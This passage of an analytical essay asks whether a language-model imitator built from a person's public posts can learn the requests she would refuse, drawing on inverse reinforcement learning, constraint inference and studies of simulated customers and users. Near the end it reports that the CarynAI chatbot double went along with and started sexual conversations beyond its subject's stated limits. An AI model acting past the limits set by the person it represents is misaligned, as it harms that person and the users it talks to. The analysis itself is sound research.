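A defender of imitation could object that the model has also learned from the writing of millions of other people, including many consultants. Even if Ana has never publicly refused a certain kind of request, the model may be able to guess her limits from those of people like her.

A model can infer Ana's limits well when they are common among people who share her visible traits and some of those people have written about them. Almost any consultant would refuse to pass one client's confidential documents to another, and professional codes prohibit it. A model could infer that Ana would refuse too, without having seen her do it. Relying on data from similar people is also sound statistical practice when there is little evidence about one person.

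The method is weaker if refusals by people similar to Ana are missing for the same reasons as hers. It then helps only if other sources, such as anonymous forums or published policies, show what these people turn down.

Guessing from similar people misses unusual limits, even with perfect knowledge of the group. Suppose 1,000 consultants have public records much like Ana's. If an airline offered each of them work with a suitable date and fee, 900 would accept and 100 would refuse on principle. If nothing in the records distinguishes the two groups, the best guess is that each consultant would accept. That guess is right 90% of the time, but it is wrong for all 100 people who have the limit.

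The same method also fails to reproduce a person's willingness to do what most others refuse. If most consultants refuse to speak without a fee but Ana enjoys speaking at schools for free, the model imitating her may turn the schools down.

Evidence about Ana herself could correct the guess, but it would take a lot of it. Suppose the 900 consultants with no objection to airlines still decline 40% of airline requests for reasons such as dates and fees, and that all refusals are equally likely to become public. One public refusal of an airline then raises the probability that Ana objects on principle from 10% to only 22%, and three raise it to 63%. If each of her refusals has a 2% chance of becoming public, she would have to turn down about 150 airline requests, on average, before three became public. A single post explaining that she doesn't work for airlines would be much stronger evidence.

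## Whether a person's limits can be inferred from their values

A model that copies Ana's posts learns how she answered past requests. An imitator that knew her values could also work out how she would answer a new one. If a tobacco company wrote to her for the first time, the imitator would weigh her dislike of smoking against the fee and reach the same answer she would. Premise 4 is that an imitator can't do this from the public record alone, because inferring refusals from values depends on facts that the record lacks.

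People's preferences can be inferred from their behaviour in some settings. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study of Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past data could not show what a lower tax would do. Economists estimated what Danes wanted in a car from how they bought and traded cars under the existing tax, then calculated how they would behave under other taxes. Google inferred what travellers care about from 110 million trips and used the result to improve Google Maps' route recommendations by 16 to 24%. In the Google case, a road map also shows the routes each traveller passed up, but nothing similar shows the alternatives Ana passed up when she wrote her posts.

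### From choices to values

Inverse reinforcement learning, the main technique for inferring preferences from behaviour, starts with what a person does and searches for a reward function. This function assigns a number to each action the person might take in each situation, with higher numbers for what the person wants more. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, searching for the behaviour that earns the most reward under a given function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied the inverse problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

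Ng and Russell assumed that the person always chooses the best option. Later methods usually assume noisy choice, in which better options are only more likely. If V_accept and V_decline are the values Ana places on accepting and declining a request, then

P(accept) = exp(βV_accept) / (exp(βV_accept) + exp(βV_decline))

where β measures how reliably she picks the better option. When β is 0 she might as well toss a coin, and as β grows she almost always takes the better one. Only the difference between the two values matters, so we can set the value of declining to 0. Let β be 1.

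Suppose each £1,000 of fee adds 1 to the value Ana places on a talk, each day of travel subtracts 2, and a school audience adds 1.5. A £2,000 talk that takes a day of travel is then worth 0, and she accepts half of such invitations. An unpaid talk at a school half a day away is worth 0.5, and she accepts 62%. She then gets her first invitation to give an unpaid talk at a school two days away. A model that only copied her answers would have no example to follow, but the talk's value can be calculated as −2.5, which gives an 8% chance that she accepts.

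The missing refusals distort this calculation too. Fitting the formula to Ana's public answers raises the value of accepting any request by 2.7, the logarithm of the 15-fold gap between her trace rates. If nothing else affects what becomes public, the relative weights are still correct, like the odds ratio for personal and professional requests. The imitator could correctly learn how much Ana likes schools and dislikes travel, yet estimate a 55% chance that she accepts the distant school's request instead of 8%. It would then be wrong about her boundary, the point at which her answer changes from yes to no.

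### Different values, same answers

Even a complete record of Ana's answers would fit many reward functions. For example, if she cared about nothing, every answer would be equally good, so her actual answers would count as optimal. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. They suggested choosing the reward function that most favours the observed behaviour over the alternatives, but this is a rule of thumb and provides no evidence about the person.

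*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly what several kinds of evidence leave undetermined about a person's values. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Suppose one model of Ana gives her 5 extra points for starting an introductory call and takes away 5 whenever the call ends, whatever she does next. Her total is the same as in a model without these points, so both models predict the same decisions.

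Other ambiguities matter once circumstances change. Suppose half of the panels Ana joins have a hostile audience, and she can't tell in advance which ones. Her answers show that an average panel is worth 1 to her, but they fit two possibilities. She might value every panel at 1, or she might value friendly ones at 4 and hostile ones at −2. Then an organiser whose audiences are hostile 90% of the time invites her. If she doesn't mind hostility, the invitation is still worth 1 and she will accept with a probability of 73%. If she hates it, the invitation is worth −1.4 and the probability is 20%.

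Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the chances of different outcomes change in enough situations, the data place essentially no restriction on the reward function in the new setting. The proof depends on letting the reward vary with the outcome, so it doesn't apply if an analyst assumes that Ana's reward depends only on the request and her answer. But that assumption would be wrong if she hates hostile audiences. They also point out that if the data never covered most of the new situations, the result will depend mainly on the learning algorithm's tendencies.

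Noise in a person's choices can help an observer measure how strong their preferences are, so the strength of their firmest boundaries is the hardest to measure. If Ana accepts 60% of talks at £1,000 and 80% of similar talks at £2,000, an observer can calculate from the formula that the extra £1,000 is worth about 1 unit to her. If she refuses every arms manufacturer, the observer can tell that she prefers refusing but not by how much, and so can't tell whether an enormous fee would change her mind.

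Watching the same person in different circumstances also helps. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that under a noisy-choice model, observers can resolve the ambiguity if they see someone act on the same reward function in sufficiently different environments or with two different degrees of patience. Ana's public record covers one career. Her circumstances may have changed when she had children, but her values may have changed at the same time. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that removing all the ambiguity is unrealistic, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

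Past behaviour sometimes settles what an agent would do in a new situation, but not always. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate what an observer can deduce about an agent's choices in a new environment, assuming that the agent acts optimally on its own model of the world and understood the old environment correctly. They wrote about AI agents, but the mathematics doesn't depend on whether the agent is an AI or a person. In their example, a medical system has been choosing between two treatments when some patients start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. The system's past behaviour is consistent with it now preferring either treatment, by as much as 0.8 in one direction and 0.4 in the other on a scale from 0 to 1.

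Bellot and colleagues give an exact test for when an observer can rule out a decision. If the only options are accepting and declining, ruling out one leaves the other. The test is easier to pass if the new conditions were already common in the old environment. It also requires data on the results of every option, which Ana's posts don't provide for the work she turned down.

### Mistakes and preferences

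All of these results assume a known link between what people want and what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that assumption. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions, not the reward function or the planner.

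For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. Ana's refusals of tobacco work could therefore come from a woman who hates tobacco and acts sensibly, one who cares about nothing and refuses out of habit, or one who longs to work for tobacco companies but always does the opposite of what she wants.

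Armstrong and Mindermann argue that scientists' usual preference for the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the last two, odd as they are. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any correct explanation must contain enough information to generate Ana's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. An odd explanation needs little more than that description and the statement that she wants to do whatever she does. A realistic explanation must also specify the strength of each of her biases, so it is probably longer. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity can't even distinguish what Ana wants from its opposite.

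This argument is partly informal, because program length depends on the programming language and nobody has a precise definition of a realistic explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann also assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. An imitator with that information could reproduce all of Ana's refusals without inferring her values. The result matters for her imitator because it has only some of her answers and needs an explanation to extend them to new requests.

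Suppose Ana once spent a weekend editing a client's 300-page report for free. She may have done it gladly, or she may have given in to pressure and regretted it. If the client asks again, an imitator meant to predict her behaviour should probably predict a yes in either case. An imitator meant to protect her limits should accept only if she did the work gladly, but the edited report alone doesn't show whether she did.

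People make this kind of judgement about each other every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong. They call these normative assumptions, and observation alone cannot supply them. A language model has probably learned many of them from human writing. They should be more helpful for recognising a common lapse, such as agreeing to too much work, than for recognising an unusual preference of Ana's.

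A newer result concerns people who misperceive how well their choices turn out. Suppose 40% of Ana's podcast appearances go well, but she remembers half of the bad ones as good, so she thinks 70% went well. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a simple model of learning, that she would make exactly the same pattern of choices as someone who remembers accurately and whose appearances do go well 70% of the time. An observer who sees just her choices can only guess which of the two she is. An observer who also knew the true rate, but assumed she remembered accurately, might wrongly conclude that she doesn't mind bad appearances.

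Biechy and colleagues show that an experimenter can detect confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes, by making an option fail several times in a row. A person with the bias keeps choosing the option, while a clear-sighted person gives it up. The test can miss a fixed distortion that doesn't depend on the person's beliefs. Someone who only reads Ana's posts can't run such a test.

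### Limits as things a person never does

Constraint inference infers a person's limits directly. A constraint is something the person will not do whatever the reward, and the method infers one when they repeatedly pass up an option with a higher reward. It seems well suited to public posts because it uses behaviour that respects the limit. In Ana's case that behaviour is mostly acceptances, which make up almost all of her record.

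Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a reward function and a full list of the available actions. The noisy-choice model gives the probability of each course of action without any limits. Forbidding some actions spreads their probability over the rest, which makes the observed behaviour more likely. The algorithm picks the constraint that removes the most probability without forbidding anything the person did, then repeats this until another constraint would add little.

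Suppose people often invite Ana to discuss her children, and that if she had no limit on the subject, she would have a 30% chance of accepting each invitation. The chance that she would then decline 50 in a row is 0.7^50, or about 2 in 100 million, so 50 refusals would be overwhelming evidence of a limit. A single refusal would be very weak evidence, because she would decline 70% of the time even without a limit.

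An outsider sees that Ana has never publicly discussed her children, but doesn't see her refusals. As before, 30% of her acceptances become public, so if she had no limit, each invitation would have a 9% chance of leading to a public discussion.

| Invitations received | Chance of no acceptance if she has no limit | Chance of no public acceptance if she has no limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
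| 1 | 70% | 91% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 39% |
| 50 | 0.000002% | 0.9% |

Ana's public silence would still be strong evidence of a limit if the outsider knew that she had received 50 invitations, but it would be no evidence if nobody had ever invited her. Her posts look the same in both cases because they don't show her opportunity set, meaning the options she had, including the requests she received.

The public record sometimes hints at a person's limits. If Ana has never mentioned her children on 40 podcasts whose hosts usually ask guests about their families, she has probably had many chances to do so. Her silence is then stronger evidence of a limit than the silence of a consultant who never gives interviews, though a host may have agreed beforehand not to ask.

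Even a complete list of a person's opportunities to do something isn't enough to infer a limit if they were unlikely to do it anyway. Scobee and Sastry tested their method on 100 simulated journeys across a nine-by-nine grid, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. It found several of the constraints but missed the ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because that move would be rare on the way to the goal even if it were allowed. Similarly, if Ana has no limit against judging dog shows but would accept only 1% of invitations, there is a 61% chance that she would decline 50 in a row.

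An analyst would also have difficulty obtaining the 30% figure. In a second experiment, Scobee and Sastry studied 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They knew how people crossed the same space without the obstacle because they had recordings of it. The method correctly found an obstacle in the middle, but it also marked three places that were not part of it. An analyst rarely has a comparable record of how Ana would behave without her limits.

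Without a baseline, a limit can look like a strong dislike. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, so constraint-inference methods generally assume that the rewards are known and look for the smallest set of constraints that fits. Suppose Ana would accept one in a thousand invitations to discuss her children at her usual fee. In the noisy-choice model, accepting is then worth 6.9 less to her than refusing. If each extra £1,000 is worth 1, another £6,900 would make her as likely to accept as refuse, whereas if she has a real limit, she would refuse at any fee. Her responses to invitations at ordinary fees can't show whether she has a limit or a strong dislike.

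Another problem is that the method never infers a limit that the person has broken even once. If Ana talked about her children on an old friend's podcast, the algorithm would have to infer a narrower limit, such as never discussing them with strangers, or no limit at all. Scobee and Sastry hoped that later work would relax this requirement. They also found that the method is more likely to infer limits that don't exist when it has few demonstrations.

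Later methods need less information about the setting. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) first learn from a robot's demonstrations how its actions change its situation. They then use this to generate nearby behaviour that would have brought more reward, and treat it as probably forbidden. They also look for places where the demonstrator stopped although going further would have brought more reward. If Ana's fees rose with distance and she took many talks about three hours away but none further, this reasoning would suggest a limit near three hours, even if no refusal had become public. The method works for robots partly because its main version takes the reward as known. A reader of Ana's posts wouldn't know what the more distant talks would have paid, or whether anyone had offered them.

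A limit inferred in one setting may also be wrong in another. According to *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025), these methods can learn a wider region than the true constraint, one that includes every situation from which the person could no longer avoid breaking it. The size of that region depends on the system. A heavy lorry has to start braking further from a wall than a small car does, although both drivers only want to avoid hitting it. Ana may decline even a first phone call with gambling companies because she finds it hard to back out later. If her imitator could easily back out, she might be happy for it to take the call.

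### How much context is missing

Many of these difficulties come from information that Ana had and the record lacks. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Leo Benac and colleagues, presents a method for estimating how much is missing. The method first finds the single reward function that best explains all the recorded choices. It then keeps that function fixed and, for each episode, such as one patient's hospital stay, finds the smallest adjustments to the reward that make the recorded choices look close to optimal. The average size of these adjustments indicates how much relevant context may be missing.

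In simulations, the average size of the adjustments roughly tracked how much information the researchers had hidden. When one hidden yes-or-no fact determined which way a traveller turned at a junction, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning predicted 68% of the actions there. Adding the adjustments raised this to over 99%, and their average size was 1.2. The average size was 1.1 when one fact controlled two junctions and 2.7 when each junction depended on a separate fact. In real records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, the size fell from 13.7 when the method was given only the time to 5.6 when it was given all the recorded measurements.

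In the earlier example of 100 identically worded podcast invitations, Ana accepted the 50 from hosts she had heard good things about. The method would show that something missing from the invitations could explain the difference, but not that it was the hosts' reputations, because, as Benac and colleagues say, the method does not recover the missing information itself. It also assumes that the decision-maker chose well, so if Ana had tossed a coin each time, it would still attribute the result to hidden context.

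The method can work with incomplete information about circumstances, but it needs a record of every action, which Ana's posts don't provide. At her usual rates, about 15 of the 50 acceptances and one of the 50 refusals would leave a public trace. A simple preference for podcasts would explain 15 of those 16 answers, so the method would need only a small adjustment and would suggest that little was missing. If the one refusal also stayed private, the record would look perfectly consistent.

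### Reasons in her own words

The best argument against premise 4 is that posts contain much more than actions. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning has to infer why Ana turned down a job, but Ana can explain in a post that she did it because the client sells cigarettes. If she writes that she regrets the weekend she spent on a client's report, readers learn that it was a mistake by her own standards. If she mentions that journalists ask about her children every month, readers learn that she has regular opportunities to talk about them.

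One public statement can be as strong evidence of a limit as many observed refusals. Suppose 10% of the people who refuse to discuss their children say so publicly, and only 0.1% of everyone else does. Such a statement from Ana would multiply the odds that she has the limit by 100. In the invitation example, each refusal multiplies the odds by only about 1.4, so it would take about 13 refusals in a row to have the same effect.

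Statements and choices can also fill gaps in each other. Skalse and colleagues, citing earlier work by Jeon and others on learning from mixed sources, prove that two sources together leave less ambiguity than either alone, provided each rules out some reward functions that the other allows. Many of the sources they studied were ambiguous in similar ways, at least within one environment, but written reasons differ enough from choices that combining the two should often help. However, they are less independent than they look, because the same person decides which choices to publicise and which reasons to give.

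Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that people's own accounts can settle what they want. They cite research in which people assessed their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, and some participants changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. This shows that self-descriptions are unreliable, but not that they are useless. A public rule can also influence the person who wrote it, because breaking it would be embarrassing, although many signatories of the Elsevier boycott broke their commitment anyway.

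Stated reasons therefore weaken premise 4 considerably. An imitator that reads "I don't work for tobacco companies, because my father died of lung cancer" has good grounds to refuse a cigarette maker, and probably a vaping company too. But the first half of that sentence states a limit, so the imitator did not have to infer it from a value. Most posts that express values are vaguer, and inferring limits from them is harder for three reasons.

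#### Thresholds

Suppose Ana writes that she loves speaking at schools and hates travelling. With the weights used earlier, 1.5 for a school and −2 for each day of travel, she is more likely than not to accept an unpaid school talk up to three-quarters of a day away. If the weight for travel were −1, the limit would be a day and a half, and she could truthfully write the same post. Ten more essays about education would add little information about her limit, but a single remark that she had turned down a school in Aberdeen because it was too far would narrow the range of possible limits.

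#### Conflicts between values

A list of a person's values doesn't show how much of one they would give up for another. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory Epstein and colleagues used in their study of posts on X, arranges 19 basic values in a circle and expects those on opposite sides to conflict. If a children's hospital asks Ana to give a free talk sponsored by a gambling company, an imitator can't tell whether she would accept from the fact that she has often praised hospitals and occasionally attacked gambling. Counting her posts on each subject doesn't help, because people may write less about their firmest convictions, which seem too obvious to mention.

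The raters in that study also agreed little with each other, which adds to the difficulty. All the people who rated a post saying that not every disability is visible thought it expressed concern for others, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. An off-the-shelf language model agreed with the raters even less than they agreed with each other. Epstein and colleagues then adapted a model to each rater using a few of that person's ratings. It predicted the person's other ratings better than other people's ratings did. But that model predicts which values a particular reader will see in a post, while an imitator of Ana would need to know which values she, the writer, holds and how strongly.

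#### Values stated for show

People sometimes post values because their audience will approve, which is one form of preference falsification. Suppose 10% of consultants who would refuse tobacco work say publicly that they would refuse it, and 5% of those who would accept it say the same. If Ana said this, it would only double the odds that she would refuse. An imitator should give more weight to statements that could harm the writer. If most of Ana's clients were tobacco companies, she would have little reason to announce that she wouldn't work for them unless she meant it.

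## How imitations of people behave when a person would decline

If the four premises hold, an imitator built from someone's public posts should accept too many requests, most often where that person's limits are unusual. A direct test would collect requests the person has really answered, send them to an imitator trained on the person's posts, and compare the refusals. Nobody appears to have published one. Researchers have mostly given their imitators other material, such as private messages, survey answers or only the conversation so far, so their results can't isolate the effect of refusals missing from a public record. The results do show how imitators behave when real people hold back, and offer some clues about why.

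### The nearest tests

In *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026), four models received the biography, follower counts and 50 public posts of each of 19 users of X, and wrote 20 new posts for each user. The users then rated every post from "Definitely not me" to "Definitely me". The researchers mixed in two of each person's real posts and discarded seven participants who didn't reliably recognise their own. Asking the users is a good idea because they could reject posts that crossed their limits. But the posts weren't replies to requests, and a user might also reject one just because it contained exclamation marks, which she never uses.

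In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), which drew on one volunteer's private messages, seven friends who had known the volunteer for at least three years ranked the volunteer's real reply and several generated ones by plausibility. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) report that the imitations failed with acquaintances but did far better with strangers. Fine-tuning captured everyday chat style better, while retrieval did better on opinions and preferences. A plausible reply can still get the person's decision wrong. If Ana usually says yes, her friends may find an acceptance more plausible even when she declined.

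Wellyanto and colleagues built an imitator of their lead author from a personality test, a description of his writing style, a short autobiography and about 434,000 of his private messages. His friends and colleagues chatted with two hidden players and guessed which was him. They picked the system over a friend impersonating him in 7 of 10 rounds, and the real author over the system in 13 of 20, though neither result is distinguishable from chance.

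The players discussed emergencies, such as getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, so they had little reason to decline anything. The author had also removed sensitive conversations from the archive to protect the other people in them, and those may have contained some of his firmest refusals. In an earlier study with only human players, people rarely identified each other by values or preferences. They relied more on vocabulary, spelling and traits such as sociability, which an imitator can copy without learning the person's limits.

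### Customers who don't buy

Sales conversations provide better evidence, because real customers often decline. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used 2,790 conversations between a Chinese matchmaking service's automated sales agent and parents seeking a match for an adult child. The parents went on to pay in 793 conversations and did not in the other 1,997. Most research on simulated users relies on paid participants who act out an assigned goal, and Chen points out that someone told to buy a flight never really decides against it.

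Chen stopped each conversation at up to three points and had a language model write the parent's next message. The model received the real conversation so far and a demographic profile with details such as education, income and the child's age, but nothing the parent had written elsewhere. A second model then assigned each message, real and simulated, to one of five stages: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4). Both messages followed the same history, so differences between them could not come from differences in the earlier conversation.

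The comparison covered 374 conversations, about half of which ended in a purchase.

| Stage of the message | Real non-buyers | Simulated non-buyers | Real buyers | Simulated buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Considering | 21.9% | 40.1% | 33.7% | 46.6% |

Simulated non-buyers showed roughly half as much resistance as real ones, and nearly twice the share seemed to be weighing a purchase. The share of their messages at the deciding stage was the same in both versions, at 4.3%. Where one parent wrote "Busy", the simulator wrote "How much?", and where another wrote "No need", it wrote "Tell me about it". On average, simulated non-buyers were 0.40 of a stage keener than real ones, and simulated buyers were 0.09 of a stage keener. Chen describes the buyers as reproduced almost exactly, although simulated buyers also considered a purchase more often than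 real ones did.

The error was largest under sales pressure. After a pitch, 45% of real replies and 75% of simulated ones were at the considering stage, compared with 3.5% and 4.7% after a neutral question. When the agent tried to close the sale, 18.9% of real replies and 10.7% of simulated ones showed resistance. The main result also held when a DeepSeek model replaced Claude as the simulator, and when a DeepSeek model did the classifying.

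The study's classifier counted both refusals, such as "No need", and deflections, such as "Busy", as resistance. Every comparison required a real message, so the study did not measure how often parents stopped replying. A parent who doesn't buy may also be limited by their budget rather than setting a boundary.

### Permission to lose interest

Telling the simulator that it may decline can correct how much it resists on average without correcting which simulated people resist. Chen tested a prompt that allowed it to be uninterested, impatient or perfunctory, to avoid a topic, or not to respond. The average error fell from 0.24 of a stage too keen to 0.04 too reluctant. But simulated non-buyers were still 0.10 too keen, and buyers were now 0.19 too reluctant, so the gap between the two groups' errors hardly changed (0.285, down from 0.304). Prompts can also change traits they weren't meant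 to change. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, found that changing an invented persona's attitude to risk often changed its choice of colours, even when they told the model that the persona had no colour preference.

Chen blames assistant training, which rewards helpful and engaged replies and includes few examples of people losing interest. The study did not test this explanation, for instance by comparing models with and without such training. Chen also argues that the simulator did not lack information, because it was given the same conversation the parent had. This is doubtful, because the parents also knew what they could afford and whether their child wanted help, and much of this may never have come up in the chat.

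Missing information alone can produce the gap between the groups. An imitator that couldn't see why Ana accepted 50 of the 100 identically worded podcast invitations might still accept half of them, but at random. It would then look too willing on the invitations she declined and too reluctant on those she accepted. The simulator with permission to disengage showed the same pattern of errors.

The original simulator was too keen with buyers as well as non-buyers, which missing information does not explain. The result may therefore come from both a general eagerness, which a change of prompt removed, and an inability to tell which customers would decline, which remained. A simulator with more personal material might be better at identifying those customers, but Chen did not test any that used retrieval or fine-tuning.

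### Simulated users who argue too much

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) found that most models imitating users argued more than real users did, so imitators are not simply too agreeable. The study used WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. It selected replies in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated, then had several models write the user's next message, given only the conversation up to that point. A judge model classified a message as pushback if it doubted or disputed what the assistant said or insisted on the user's position.

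| Who wrote the next message | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

The first two rows come from 1,777 conversations. The Claude models wrote replies for only 200, in which real users behaved much as they did overall. Luna argued equally often whether the assistant agreed or disagreed with it. The other models came closer to the real users' 12-point difference, but only Haiku argued less than people did.

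Luna's pushback depended much more than real users' did on whether the assistant was right. Luna pushed back 16% of the time when the assistant endorsed a position that a judge model considered correct, and 58% of the time when the judge considered it incorrect. Real users pushed back 7% and 12% of the time. In one conversation, a user claimed that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, writing as that user, explained why it was wrong. An imitator of Ana with the same habit might correct a mistaken date in a conference invitation and then agree to speak without a fee.

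Extending this from arguing to declining is only an analogy, and the measurements are rough. After a challenge, 21% of Luna's messages said that the assistant had misunderstood ("I meant ..."), and about half of those were a way of insisting. Counting them as pushback would cut Luna's shortfall from 12 points to between 5 and 8. The shortfall remained with one of two other judge models and almost disappeared with the other. The main comparison also leaves out users who quit after the assistant's reply, although quitting is a common way to decline to continue.

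Huang then showed Luna three real replies from similar conversations in which the assistant had taken the same stance. Luna's pushback fell to about 24%, nearer the human level, but it still pushed back about equally often after challenges (24.0%) and endorsements (23.5%). Randomly chosen replies had about the same effect. The examples taught Luna how often people push back, but not when. This matters for premise 3 because the examples included pushback, so giving an imitator examples of refusals may not be enough to teach it when to refuse. However, three replies by strangers are little to learn from, and several hundred answers by one person could teach more.

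A different prompt, which instructed Luna to use only what the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed, restored the human pattern. The difference between challenges and endorsements rose to 12 points, compared with 10 for real users in the same conversations. But this prompt named the cue that Luna had failed to respond to. A builder could write a similar prompt for Ana only after finding out which features of a request matter to her.

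Claude models were too easily interested when playing customers in one study and too ready to argue when playing users in the other. Assistant training could plausibly produce both, since a good assistant keeps a conversation going and corrects mistakes. The contrast could also come from differences between the two settings, and neither study's results can distinguish between these explanations.

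### Polite customers with assigned goals

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people. Both groups played airline or shop customers in the same 165 tasks and dealt with the same automated agent. Written instructions gave each player a goal, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The simulators were not imitating anyone in particular.

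The simulated customers were easier to deal with than people. GPT-4o, one of the older models, was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. It switched to another approach in 19% of messages, compared with 8% for people, who were more likely to blame the agent. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers and as many as 77.8% with simulated ones. The best simulator scored 76 out of 100 for overall resemblance to people, while groups of people compared with each other scored 93.

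Four models that other researchers had fine-tuned to behave like users or characters scored only 47 to 67. In a small test, a prompt that described the known differences made GPT-5-mini more humanlike in some respects but lowered its overall score from 71 to 65.

Nobody in this study could choose not to want the flight, so the study shows how simulators pursue a goal, not whether they would have accepted it. The human participants were also acting, and a real passenger might have been ruder or given up sooner. Zhou and colleagues detected reactions by matching words and phrases throughout each conversation, so some of the reactions they detected may have had nothing to do with the agent's mistakes. Still, the readiness to change approach could matter for Ana, because her double might correctly refuse a request and then agree at the second attempt, when she would have kept refusing.

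### What 500 answers add

Chen, Huang and Zhou's group gave their simulators little or no information about particular individuals. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), a team based at Columbia University, instead built twins of American survey participants by putting each person's answers to about 500 questions into a model's prompt. The participants and their twins then answered the same questions in 19 new studies, on subjects including privacy, politics and job applications.

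The researchers measured accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. They also calculated a correlation, which shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did too.

| What the model had about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
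|---|---|---|
| Answers to about 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the twins hundreds of personal answers improved their accuracy by 0.002 over demographics alone, which was not statistically significant. It did improve the correlation, so the twins got better at ranking people but no closer to each person's actual answer.

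When a model predicts people's limits, getting each limit right matters more than ranking the people correctly. Suppose Ana will travel up to two hours for an unpaid talk, and her colleague Ben up to four. A model given only their demographics might predict three hours for both. Given their full answers, it might predict three for Ana and five for Ben. The order is now right, but each prediction is an hour too high, so both digital twins would accept some talks that the real person would decline.

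The twins' answers were also closer to those of the underlying model with no personal information (an average distance of 0.175) than to those of the people they represented (0.252). Twins varied less than people did on 154 of the 164 measures. A limit that distinguishes Ana from other consultants is an unusual answer, so an imitation that favours typical answers is likely to omit it. The correlation was lower on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable. Twins also rated targeted advertising as less intrusive than their human counterparts did, which hints that they might consent to uses of personal data that the person would refuse.

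Personal data may still help predict limits despite these figures. One answer at the wrong end of the scale would lower a twin's average accuracy across 164 questions by only 0.006, so success or failure on a few firm limits would barely change the average. More than half of the original questions came from personality tests, which don't record how anyone responded to a request. Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. They also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1, but found no better method overall. Later models may make better use of the same answers.

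Participants gave their answers in a survey, so public posting did not contribute to the twins' errors. A builder with a complete record of Ana's refusals could therefore still end up with a double that behaves much like a typical consultant.

### CarynAI

The case of CarynAI is more dramatic than the small average differences measured in experiments of this kind, but it is harder to interpret. In May 2023, the company Forever Voices launched CarynAI, a chatbot double of the influencer Caryn Marjorie, and charged fans $1 a minute to talk to it. According to The Conversation, users became sexually aggressive, and the bot went along with them and also started sexual conversations. After the chief executive of Forever Voices was arrested, Marjorie sold the rights to use her double to another firm, BanterAI, whose version was supposed to be more friendly than romantic. Users were aggressive again.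 Marjorie said that if they wanted to act out a dark fantasy, "CarynAI would play back into that fantasy", and she shut it down in early 2024.

This behavior has at least four possible causes, and missing refusals are only part of the first, even though it looks like a typical case of an imitator that copies a person's voice but not her limits.

Accounts of the training material conflict. Fortune (2023) reported that the developers analysed 2,000 hours of Marjorie's deleted YouTube videos to build the bot's speech and personality, then added GPT-4. Digital Trends reported that the videos trained only the voice and that GPT-4 handled the conversation. Newshub's *Caryn Marjorie says her 'AI girlfriend' digital twin has gone rogue* (2023) cites the bot's website, which gave 2,000 hours as the time spent designing and coding the bot. If the videos shaped what the bot said, their lack of refusals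 may have contributed to its behaviour, because people making videos seldom have to turn down a stranger's sexual request on camera. If the videos shaped only the voice, her public record had almost no influence on the bot's responses.

The second possible cause is the underlying model and its instructions. PetaPixel's *Influencer Rents Out AI Version of Herself Which Immediately Goes Rogue* (2023) reports that the developers designed the bot to be "flirty and fun", and that Marjorie said they had not programmed it to be sexually explicit. Her limit therefore lay somewhere between flirting and explicit talk. An instruction to flirt doesn't specify where, so the threshold may have come from GPT-4.

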